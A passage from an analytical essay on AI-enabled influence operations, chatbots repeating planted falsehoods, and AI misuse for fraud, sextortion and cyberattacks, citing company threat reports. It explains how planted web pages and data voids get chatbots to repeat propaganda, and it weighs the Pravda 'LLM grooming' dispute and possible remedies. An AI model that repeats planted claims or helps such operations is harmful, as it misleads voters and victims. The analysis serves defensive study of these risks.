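"Bogus Bylines", an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time, is more informative about distribution because its operators used the same tool for two kinds of content. They had ChatGPT polish long articles about the US-Iran war and write to editors as seven invented journalists. They also had it write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2.

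Roughly a dozen online outlets published almost 100 of the articles. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, while the comments attracted few likes, views or replies. Both were produced with the help of a language model, so the difference probably came from where the text appeared. An outlet's readers already followed it, whereas a comment from an unknown account had to attract attention by itself. This is good evidence for premise 3.

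Even the articles had only modest success. They often drew few comments or reactions, and follower counts don't show how many people read them. According to NPR, one of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, where anyone can publish without staff review. A better example of editors being fooled is the Middle East Monitor, which published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors.

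Category 4 may also be generous, because a dozen websites would not meet Nimmo's definition of traditional media. He defined traditional media as outlets whose main business is not online, such as newspapers and broadcasters, and counted an operation as having reached them only if its content appeared in print or on air.

### How much AI contributed

OpenAI concluded that both operations closely resembled complex influence operations from before AI, and that AI had made some of the work easier. In Nimmo's 2020 paper, operations had already reached every category on the scale, so a high rating alone isn't evidence that AI helped.

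ChatGPT does not seem to have been decisive in "Dark Clark", where it mostly saved the operators time on paperwork. The school story needed a convincing email in Spanish, a false sender address and contacts in the press. Anyone fluent in Spanish could have written the email, and the researchers at the front organisation wrote much of its output themselves. ChatGPT helped with some of the fakes, including supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but NPR reports that generating fake material was a minority of the workload.

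AI probably mattered more to the Iranians. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that it was more than a shortcut for them, because it helped them write English that legitimate outlets would publish, which a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier. Some older evidence supports this. Nimmo mentions an Iranian operation from early 2020 that wrote "U.S. navay" for "U.S. Navy", and researchers used the misspelling to track copies of its text. The Burke Institute's website, whose articles did not come from ChatGPT, similarly called Germany's traffic-light coalition "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

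The Iranian operation produced almost 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026, or six or seven a month. One competent freelance writer could have produced that many, so the operation did not need AI for volume. It seems to have worked for hire, so AI may have saved it the cost of a writer and the risk that the writer would reveal the operation.

Using ChatGPT also put the operators at greater risk of exposure than using human staff would have, because OpenAI can investigate how its product is used. Linvill thinks the Russians' wish to save effort on their reports helped get them caught. The Burke Institute was exposed in the same way, when an investigation of AI-written posts led OpenAI to the much larger operation behind them.

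Premise 5 is therefore false if it means that no operation using AI has reached a wide public. If it means that AI has added little to what such operations achieve, there is little evidence against it so far, the best of it being Iranian articles in small outlets. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the second meaning in their comparison when they discount lies that people could already produce cheaply.

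### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, cyberattacks and propaganda. The table lists nine of its influence cases.

| Who Anthropic linked it to | What they used Claude to produce | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operators in the Central African Republic | Scripts and stories for a local radio station | 4 |
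| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles, captions and voiceovers | Not rated |
| Three Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans, manuals and posts | 3 |
| One person in Bangladesh supporting the Awami League party | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
| Officials of the United Arab Emirates | Fake human rights reports, UN testimony and files on critics | 3 |
| LKM, a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
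| A Turkish technology company | A platform running about 1,000 fake accounts, aimed at Malaysia | 2 |
| The Iranian opposition group MEK | Messages impersonating a real activist, and invented spokespeople | 2 |
| One person in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets praising a minister | 1 |

Anthropic reports that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. State media, including FM and shortwave radio and television, had the widest real audiences. In the Central African Republic, the station that broadcast the Russian stories every day already had listeners before Claude made its propaganda cheaper to produce. The mercenary company Wagner set up the station in 2017, according to an investigation that Anthropic cites.

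The French agency's operation is a clearer test of what publishing in volume achieves without an audience. Its sites published in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake commenting accounts promoted them on X. Most articles got little visible reaction. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build an audience. But the agency had registered its sites in mid-2025, so it had at least several months to find readers.

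Some of the ratings are hard to reconcile. Anthropic rated the Malaysian platform Category 2 because its content had appeared on several platforms with no evidence of spreading further. It rated the Bangladeshi operation Category 3, although it also found no evidence that this operation's content had spread beyond the channels that posted it. Under Nimmo's definition, both would be Category 2. The Malaysian platform's dashboard showed millions of views for one official's account, but these figures came from software designed to inflate them.

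The Breakout Scale can also understate what an operation has done. The MEK operation had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram messages by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know an AI was involved. Its operators also built profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest histories. Somebody could go to prison if the wrong people obtained such a profile, yet the operation rated only a 2 because its posts stayed within its own network. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a new framework because the scale suits operations meant to go viral but fits poorly when they work through relationships with individuals or small communities.

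The Emirati case raises the same difficulty. Its operator wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, where persuading a few dozen diplomats may matter more than reaching a million viewers. Anthropic's overview lists such testimony as delivered, but in the case study the company says it could not confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience.

### Elections

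Kapoor and Narayanan tested their claim on the 2024 elections. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) reviews every case in a collection of political AI content compiled by WIRED magazine. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For the rest, they estimated that similar content would have been cheap to make without AI, since a propagandist can hire an actor, edit a photograph or attach a false caption to a real video. They also cited a News Literacy Project count in which such crude fakes were about seven times as common as AI-generated ones.

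The review is good evidence against the predictions of a flood of deepfakes in 2024, but weaker evidence about influence operations in general, because journalists are more likely to notice a striking fake video than a thousand dull comments. An item that is cheap to make once by hand may also be expensive to make in 20 languages. The review compared the cost of making the content and did not measure whether any of it affected a vote.

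Later cases have the same gap. Before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025, the former Sputnik editor in Anthropic's report helped spread invented claims about President Maia Sandu. Where Anthropic could match the operation's text to a published Telegram post, the post had about 2,000 views, though related stories also ran on larger Russian outlets. Sandu's party kept its majority, but it might have won by more without the campaign, and nobody compared voters who had seen the claims with similar voters who had not.

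A rough calculation shows how many views an operation would need to erase a candidate's winning margin. Suppose the candidate wins by 10,000 votes. The operation would have to get 5,000 people to switch sides to produce a tie. Chen and colleagues' most cautious assumption is that viewers at home keep 1% of the effect a campaign video had in the survey, which means that one person changes their mind for every 2,000 views. The operation would then need 10 million views, all from people who can vote in that election. If viewers kept 14% of the effect, it would need about 714,000. The 255,000 YouTube views of Stop News would persuade about 130 people on the first assumption and 1,800 on the second, and those people would be spread across several countries.

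Most of the operations in the companies' reports fall far short of either figure. An election decided by a few hundred votes would be easier to swing, but an operator would have to know in advance which election would be that close. An operation could also affect a result without changing anyone's opinion of the candidates, for example by keeping people at home with a false report that their polling station has closed.

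Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Frenkel and colleagues and Drozdiak reported on what the operators attempted. To learn whether those attempts made a difference, researchers would need to find out how many voters in close races saw the content and compare them with similar voters who did not. Evidence that nobody tampered with voting machines, or that platforms removed many fake accounts, would not answer that question.

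### Operations that nobody has found

The evidence AI companies publish about influence operations comes entirely from their own users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions an actor whose operation OpenAI had stopped in 2024 and who later turned up in a case that Anthropic exposed. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published its findings. An operator who moves to a downloadable model leaves no record with any company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that Chinese plans for what officials call "cyber special operations" emphasise Chinese models running on the operators' own computers.

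The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones it found, so they probably look more impressive than typical misuse. Commercial interests may also influence the choice, because a company that sells access to a model has reason to show that it catches abusers and that they achieve little. OpenAI's June 2026 report covered propaganda against data centres and OpenAI itself, and the company benefits if readers associate that criticism with China. OpenAI acknowledged, however, that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had.

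Operators also exaggerate. The "Dark Clark" reports claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Other investigators had already linked both to Politology, a Russian network. OpenAI could not tell whether Politology was also behind the reports. OpenAI did find the published articles for the school story itself, so the evidence that they were published does not depend on the operators' word.

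The same reports are a reason to worry about undetected operations. Before October 2026, the press had covered the school story as an ordinary local controversy. OpenAI linked it to a Russian operation because the people responsible had described it to ChatGPT. If they had written their reports without AI, the articles and the politician's reaction would still have been public, but the incident might not have appeared on any list of influence operations. The small number of known successes is therefore weaker evidence for premise 5 than it seems.

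Researchers could estimate how many operations nobody has found by using a method that biologists use to count animals. If one team finds 30 operations, another finds 20, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 ÷ 6 = 100, of which the two teams have found 44. The 20 and the 6 are invented. The method assumes that the teams work independently, but in practice they exchange tips. OpenAI alerted Anthropic to the activity in Kenya, and outside investigators led Anthropic to the radio station. Such tips increase the overlap, which makes the estimated total too low. Operations that are hard for everybody to find also make it too low.

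In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that AI companies should report on these operations regularly, as social media companies do. This would help with selective publication, especially if companies also reported how many minor cases they had left out. It wouldn't help with operations that use downloadable models, which platforms would have to detect, as they sometimes can. For example, after OpenAI shared information about the Burke Institute, Meta found that its operators had tried to place invented papers by fictitious authors on real academic websites.

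None of this would show whether the operations change opinions. EU DisinfoLab, a research organisation in Brussels, still considers assessing impact one of the field's biggest challenges, partly because researchers don't agree on whether impact means online reach, changed attitudes or real-world events. The companies' reports on real operations don't measure attitudes. The persuasion experiments did, but they didn't study real operations.

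### The forecast of AI swarms

The poor record of influence operations using AI so far may not predict the results of operations that work differently. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Daniel Schroeder and colleagues forecast coordinated groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories over long periods. The accounts would pursue a common goal, but each would write in its own way. They would adapt to how people responded and need little human supervision. The researchers worry most about false consensus. People often judge what is normal or true partly by what those around them seem to think, and a swarm could show them hundreds of accounts that seem independent and all agree.

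Parts of this already exist, for example in the crude agent-run campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues described. In the MEK operation, the operators shared an AI agent with long-term memory files, which let it keep producing content without a person directing each session, though a committee still approved the content. The Bangladeshi operator had automated almost everything, from inventing the news to scheduling videos, but the videos were scheduled months in advance rather than adapted to an audience.

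Investigators could confirm the technical half of the forecast only with logs from a single operation in which many accounts lasted for months and changed their messages in response to what real people wrote. The Breakout Scale would not help much, because a swarm that took over discussion in one town's Facebook group would be rated Category 1 no matter how many residents it convinced.

The other half of the forecast is that swarms would change what people believe. Platforms that find a swarm could test this by comparing the groups where the fake accounts were active with similar groups where they were not. They could check whether genuine members began to repeat the swarm's claims and whether they stopped after its removal. Because the operators may have chosen groups whose members already leaned toward their views, the comparison would have to start from what people in both sets of groups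 were writing before the first fake account arrived.

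## When false claims planted by others come out of chatbots

Propagandists can use a chatbot to write false stories, and a chatbot can also repeat their stories to other people. Someone publishes a falsehood, a chatbot finds it and gives it as an answer, and a user who asked in good faith believes it. The person who planted the claim meant to deceive, while the chatbot made an ordinary error. This harm does not clearly fit into Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, because it requires both deliberate deception and over-reliance.

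### The video about James Talarico

In October 2026 the Democrat James Talarico was running for a US Senate seat in Texas. The newsletter writer Shalev (2026) reports in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* that a month earlier, someone had opened an account on X under a real man's name and photograph. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, the account posted a video, probably AI-generated, in which a supposed former student falsely accused Talarico of abusing him. Shalev reports that about 15 bots shared it at once and that an account with 185,000 followers then shared it too.

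The video drew more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had spread a similar false accusation against Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, in 2024. On 21 October, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported that the real man, Zyon Lewis, said he was not the person in the video.

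That same morning NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Microsoft's Copilot repeated the video's allegation, and so did two Google tools, Gemini and AI Overview. The pages AI Overview cited contained nothing about it. A bare "yes" would have been literally true, since someone in the video had accused him, but it would have misled anyone who did not know the accuser was an impostor.

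Brandt concludes that AI is now "a distribution method" for influence operations as well as a writing tool. If she is right, premise 3 is doubtful, because chatbots would be handling distribution, the part propagandists find hardest. But X had already shown the video to hundreds of thousands of people without chatbots. Nobody has reported how many people asked a chatbot about it, so no figures support Brandt's view that an answer reaches a much broader audience than a social media post. Her point about authority is stronger, because people who doubt a video may ask a chatbot to check it, and a false answer then misleads them even though they were being careful.

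It is also unclear whether Storm-1516 wanted chatbots to repeat the claim. Brandt thinks the group may have benefited only by accident, which is plausible because the video could do harm through views alone.

### How planted pages become answers

A claim can enter a chatbot's answers in two ways. Developers may collect it with the text they use to train the model, usually months before release. Or the chatbot may retrieve it when a user asks a question, by searching the web and having the model write an answer from the pages it finds. The Talarico video was less than a day old, so the chatbot almost certainly retrieved the claim.

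Retrieval makes answers more accurate when good pages exist. But in a data void, a topic with few reliable pages, planted claims dominate the search results. The search engine returns the best matches it has, however poor, and the model has little to compare them with. In one demonstration, a journalist published a single blog post claiming to be a champion hot-dog eater, which no other page contradicted. Myle reports in *Google’s AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles* that Google's AI search features were repeating the claim within 24 hours.

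Some voids close within hours, but others last longer. In June 2025 a rumour spread that flight-tracking data showed China sending military aid to Iran. Six days after it first appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether it was true, and six repeated it as fact.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Someone could fill such voids on purpose by flooding the web with pages. The Pravda network, unrelated to the Soviet newspaper, is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. It only republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 a research group, the American Sunlight Project, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic known as "grooming" language models.

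A month later, NewsGuard declared the tactic a success. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They also stated that the 3.6 million articles it published in 2024 were now incorporated into the outputs of Western AI systems, but their audit could not show this because it tested only 15 false claims. Their evidence of intent includes a Moscow talk in which John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned propagandist, told Russian officials that pushing their narratives could "change worldwide AI".

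Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested the theory in April 2025 and found little support for it (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each in Manchester and in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the sites to support a false claim.

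| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Claims tested | 15 falsehoods the network had spread | 5 from NewsGuard's report, 3 well-known ones, 5 obscure ones found in Pravda stories |
| How they asked about one claim | "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" | "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" |
| Answers repeating a falsehood | 33% | 5% |

The wording probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. The question presupposed a ban that never happened, and six of the chatbots confirmed it, according to The Daily Declaration (2025). Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and told the chatbots to answer yes or no, explain the answer and list sources. Few ordinary users give such instructions, which may have made the chatbots more careful. None of the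 32 answers to their version cited a Pravda site, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. People who have just heard a rumour might ask either question, so neither test measures how often real users encounter false claims.

NewsGuard's method also mixes different kinds of user. Its 2024 audit tested each false story with a neutral question, a leading question and a request from a "malign actor" who wanted disinformation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Lawfare reports that the chatbots repeated the false claims 31.75% of the time. With equal numbers of each prompt type, a rate of about a third could mean that the chatbots misled a third of honest users, or that they misled none and did whatever the malign actor asked. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts for 2025, and that it counted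 answers as repeating a false claim even when they mentioned it to flag it as disinformation.

Timing may matter too. By the time Alyukov and colleagues ran their test, NewsGuard's report had been public for almost seven weeks and news outlets had covered it. Anyone searching for the Truth Social story could then find pages explaining that it was false, so NewsGuard may have filled some of the voids it had found.

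Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would make chatbots cite Pravda on all sorts of questions, but the chatbots never cited it on the three well-known claims, which reputable media had debunked. All 34 citations came in answers to NewsGuard's questions and the obscure ones, and 28 of them came from Copilot, which cited Pravda in 35% of its answers to those questions. This is good evidence that chatbots cite Pravda when there are few other sources to find.

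It is weaker evidence about what the network's owners want. A network that republishes everything will fill obscure voids without choosing them, and its owners may be content with that. The data also don't explain most of the false answers. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 and never cited Pravda. It may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or made them up. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that hallucination was the main cause, because several chatbots supported the same falsehoods, but they could not rule it out.

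Later work on fact-checks makes the grooming theory more credible in one respect. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, co-written by Morgan Wack, who also worked on the DCWeekly study, found that models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had debunked, compared with 76% of other false stories. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to refute, which would explain part of the difference. But the models also repeated vocabulary from corrections published before their training ended. If corrections can change a model's answers, enough falsehoods might too.

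### What tests found in 2026

By August 2026, leading questions fooled the best-known chatbots much less often. Blachez and a colleague at NewsGuard wrote 30 questions for the American broadcaster NPR, based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot rejected the premise. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that six chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. In 18 of 120 searches on four search engines, or 15%, the relevant links on the first page offered only false information.

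Wack said that concerns about foreign influence on AI should be judged against existing search tools, according to Michigan Public's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). By that standard, someone who switches from a search engine to a chatbot is less likely to come away with only the propagandist's version, so the switch could reduce harm. On average, the AI summaries above search results did worse than ordinary links, but Google's were mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half the questions and failed on most of those.

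The NPR test provides little evidence about how chatbots respond to a rumour on its first day. Its stories dated from December 2025 to July 2026, so journalists had usually had weeks to correct them. The Talarico claim was new, and hundreds of thousands of people had just seen it. Alyukov and colleagues reassure readers that users encounter planted claims only when they ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic, but a great many people may ask such questions during breaking news.

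In August 2026, NewsGuard found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time. That figure counts vague answers as well as answers that repeated the falsehood, so the comparable figure for the chatbots in NPR's test is about 25%, not 7%. The Chinese chatbots still failed about twice as often, on claims that their own government favours.

### How to count the harm

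An inaccurate output is by definition unintended. Gemini's repetition of Storm-1516's accusation therefore counts as deliberate misuse if the group hoped for it, but as an inaccurate output if the group cared only about views on X. A voter who believed the answer would be misled in both cases. The classification depends on the group's motive, which investigators may never discover.

The choice can decide which risk looks larger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that errors nobody planted do harm equal to 100,000 injuries a year, misuse without any chatbot error does harm equal to 80,000, and planted claims repeated by chatbots do harm equal to 40,000.

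| Where the planted claims are counted | Inaccurate outputs | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Under inaccurate outputs | 140,000 | 80,000 |
| Under deliberate misuse | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| Under both | 140,000 | 120,000 |
| Separately | 100,000 | 80,000 |

Misuse has the larger total only in the second row. Moving the planted claims from one heading to the other can reverse the ranking only if they do more harm than the gap between the other two totals, which is 20,000 here. Counting them under both headings adds the same amount to each, so it never changes which of the other two totals is larger. But it counts their harm twice, so the columns add up to 260,000 instead of the real total of 220,000.

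Counting these cases as both inaccuracy and misuse is still right for choosing remedies, since stopping either whoever planted the claim or the chatbot's error would prevent the harm. A separate category is better for comparing the two risks, because it shows how much the result depends on how these cases are classified.

In one fraud case, AI may have caused little of the harm. The FBI alleges that an Oregon man, Daejon Love, posed as a San Francisco 49ers football player and, with an accomplice, took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. Some victims grew suspicious and looked him up. Search engines and AI tools occasionally confirmed his story because of his social media posts, according to court documents quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026). Love also used Google's error to deceive others by posting screenshots of an AI Overview that described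 him as a 49ers player.

The average loss was about $50,000. If five of the women would have backed out without a false AI answer, AI added about $250,000 of the harm. The other $1.05 million was ordinary fraud, which counts as neither inaccurate AI output nor deliberate misuse of AI. Five is a guess, and $250,000 would be too high if an ordinary search would have fooled some of them anyway.

### Remedies that work against both

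Brandt wants chatbots to warn users when information is scarce or thinly sourced, as many search engines do. Such a warning would help with both planted claims and accidental errors, because claims a model invents have no source and planted ones often have only one. Checking whether the cited pages support the answer would also help with both. It would probably have stopped the AI Overview about Talarico, and it would catch many of the unsupported claims that Oumi found in ordinary summaries.

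These checks have to trace where a claim began, since 150 Pravda sites carrying the same story could otherwise be counted as 150 sources. They also have to confirm that a named source published it. According to Decode39, NewsGuard found that Claude had repeated a false claim that the French magazine Le Point had reported mass desertion by Ukrainian soldiers treated in France. Meta's chatbot seems to have made the same mistake in NPR's test, and the story came from a video impersonating the magazine.

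The wording of a warning also matters. Alyukov and colleagues found that about a third of the answers that cited Pravda without endorsing its claims presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one called a Pravda site a source of disinformation. A user could reasonably conclude from that phrase that the truth was somewhere in the middle. A warning that the only source is an anonymous account opened last month would be much more useful. True stories also start with few sources, so a chatbot should add the warning to its answer rather than refuse to discuss the subject.

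Blocking known propaganda sites solves only part of the problem. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed blacklisted disinformation sites from its training text, citing NewsGuard's audit as a reason. That reduces the risk from Pravda, but not from honest mistakes or a new account on X. Planted claims can also bypass a blacklist if a respectable site repeats or cites them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily cited Pravda pages.

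Publishing corrections quickly helps both people and chatbots. In a trial by Full Fact, chatbots made 39 major errors about circulating false claims in five months, and some gave corrected answers days later, often citing the charity's own articles. In an election, a delay of days may be too long. Texans were already voting when the Talarico video appeared, and those who voted that week could not change their ballots after reading a better answer.

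## Deliberate misuse beyond disinformation

In their response to the March 2023 open letter, Narayanan and Kapoor compared careless reliance on false answers with one kind of deliberate misuse, disinformation. Criminals also use language models to defraud people and break into computer systems, and some people use image models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. These harms are already happening, but the worst feared outcome of misuse, in which a model helps someone make a biological weapon, is still speculative.

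Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that the LLaMA leak would cause a wave of scams, because they could find hardly any reports of malicious use. There are now many such reports.

### Fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports of online crime, counted AI-related scams for the first time in its 2025 figures, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

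| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email fraud | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All types | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

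The FBI's full breakdown of AI-related losses by type adds up to only about $799 million, so the shares for some types may be slightly too low.

A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions artificial intelligence, even if nobody has established that the criminal used any. A complaint about a fake company that promised to trade shares with AI would therefore be counted even if people had written the whole sales pitch, while a complaint from someone who never realised that a chatbot had written the messages would be left out.

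The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and the total for investment fraud demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The claim about victims is plausible, but the gap doesn't demonstrate it, because the gap would be the same if AI had played no part in the other $8 billion.

AI-related complaints involve an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average of $20,699. This is weak evidence that AI makes scams more lucrative, because investment fraud accounts for most of the AI-related losses, and its victims lose large sums with or without AI.

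None of these figures measures added harm, since many of the victims would have lost their money even without AI. If a tenth of the losses in the AI-related complaints would not have happened without AI, the added harm is $89 million. If criminals used AI in cases that made up half of all losses, and a tenth of those losses depended on it, the added harm is about $1 billion. As an estimate of added harm, the official figure of $893 million could therefore be ten times too high or somewhat too low.

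The trend in total reported losses is weak evidence of whether AI has made fraud worse. Losses rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT appeared, and by between 21% and 33% in each of the next three years. Percentage growth slowed, but it might have slowed more without AI, as banks and the public learned to recognise older scams.

### How swindlers use models

In February 2026, OpenAI described two scam operations that were very likely run from Cambodia. The company divides a typical scam into three stages: the "ping" (making contact), the "zing" (stirring up emotion) and the "sting" (taking the money).

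The "Date Bait" operation targeted young men in Indonesia with paid advertisements for a fake dating agency. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Human workers then took over on Telegram, where they used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the victims to pay for a series of "tasks", each costing more than the last.

The workers also used ChatGPT for routine office work, such as translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff and producing daily reports that listed how much the scammers hoped to take from each victim. In a few cases, users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

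The second operation, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers from at least six invented firms, offered to recover the money, and asked for fees in advance. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, sometimes asking for a reply in the style of a lawyer, and they also generated fake membership cards for a bar association. The websites OpenAI found included one that impersonated the FBI's complaint centre.

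Messages from the "Date Bait" scammers suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure.

These cases partly support premise 3, that distribution is the hard part. OpenAI judged that how a scam reaches people plays a significant role in its success, however much AI the scammers use, and that targeted advertisements were a key driver of engagement in "Date Bait". But a scammer can afford distribution. Chen and colleagues assumed that a YouTube advertisement costs 5 cents a view, so the $40,000 lost by one victim would pay for 800,000 views. A propagandist who bought the same views would, on their most cautious assumption, change the minds of about 400 people and earn nothing to spend on the next campaign.

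Premise 4 is even less relevant to fraud. If a scam reaches a million people and 25 of them lose $40,000 each, it makes $1 million. A persuasion experiment would not detect an effect on one person in 40,000.

Savings on labour are the weaker part of the argument that AI makes fraud worse. According to the FBI, criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run their cryptocurrency investment scams largely with forced labour by victims of human trafficking, so they save little on wages by using a model. They may gain more from fluent translation, which lets the same workers target people in other countries.

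Police could estimate the added harm if they seized records like the daily reports in "Date Bait". Those reports listed each victim and the staff assigned to them, so investigators could compare how much workers took in before and after they started using a chatbot.

### Sexual images made without consent

Someone can now use an image model to turn an ordinary photograph of a classmate or colleague into a sexual picture. The person pictured may never have sent anyone an intimate photograph, and may not even know the person who made the fake.

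Premises 3 and 4 don't apply to this harm. A picture sent to 30 classmates can humiliate its subject, although an influence operation with that reach would be in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale. The picture can do this even if the classmates know it is fake, so the harm doesn't depend on changing their opinions. If the person who made the picture uses it only to threaten the victim, nobody else may ever see it.

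The argument that lies were already easy to write doesn't apply here either, because a convincing fake photograph used to take skill and time to make. This was one reason Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from open image models in this area.

The FBI's figures show only part of the scale of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of a victim to get money or more images. In 2025 the FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about it and referred more than 5,700 of these, all involving minors, to a national centre for missing and exploited children. Among victims who gave their age, about half were under 30. The FBI does not say how many cases involved AI-made pictures, but it says some begin with a stranger who claims to have a revealing picture already. An image model can make that threat credible against anyone with a photograph online.

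In 2025, 214 complaints about the sexual abuse or exploitation of children also mentioned AI, with combined losses of $9,866. The true number of cases is surely far higher, because shame and fear often keep victims from reporting, as the FBI notes. Some of the complaints may also involve uses of AI other than making images.

The $9,866 is about $46 per complaint, compared with $145,000 for AI-related investment fraud. Ranking these crimes by financial loss would put child exploitation near the bottom, so a comparison of inaccurate outputs with misuse can't rely on that measure alone.

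### Cyberattacks

Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes attackers who used Claude against other people's computer systems. Its main cases give an idea of the scale.

| Who carried out the attacks | Organisations affected | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian espionage group | More than 20 targeted | Over 300,000 national identity records from one government authority, and email from at least eight organisations |
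| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Thousands of customers of one software company, and about 200 of another | Millions of payment card records from a technology provider, and access to tens of millions of airline passengers' records |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 targeted | Personal data on students and on citizens of a Southeast Asian country |
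| One French-speaking activist | 42 targeted, at least 14 entered | Data on political parties' donors and members, including about 140,000 records from a campaign platform |
| A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | About 26 gigabytes from an earlier victim, for which the attacker sought at least $1.5 million |

The activist's case affected individuals most directly. The activist combined the stolen data with material from earlier breaches and published a service that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement.

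ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic says campaigns on this scale would have needed many skilled operators even a year earlier.

How much of this harm AI added is less certain. The attacks used familiar weaknesses, and Anthropic notes that people still chose the targets and directed every step in several of the most serious ones. The company argues that AI mainly changed the economics of attacks. Suppose an attack on a small firm costs $10,000 in labour, but the firm would pay only $5,000. The attack loses money, but if AI cuts the labour cost to $1,000, it makes a profit. If the company is right, the added harm falls mostly on victims who were previously not worth attacking.

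As with influence operations, Anthropic reported only its most notable cases. It sells a security product, so it benefits when readers worry about AI attacks, but it also has an obvious reason not to publicize what criminals do with Claude. It gives no total for the victims' losses, and the number of stolen records is a poor substitute because most people whose data leaks may never be harmed.

Victims can't fill this gap, because they rarely know what tools an attacker used. In 2025, the FBI recorded only 60 AI-related complaints about data breaches and 16 about ransomware, which locks a computer until its owner pays. Yet the attackers in Anthropic's report took data belonging to thousands of customers of a single software company.

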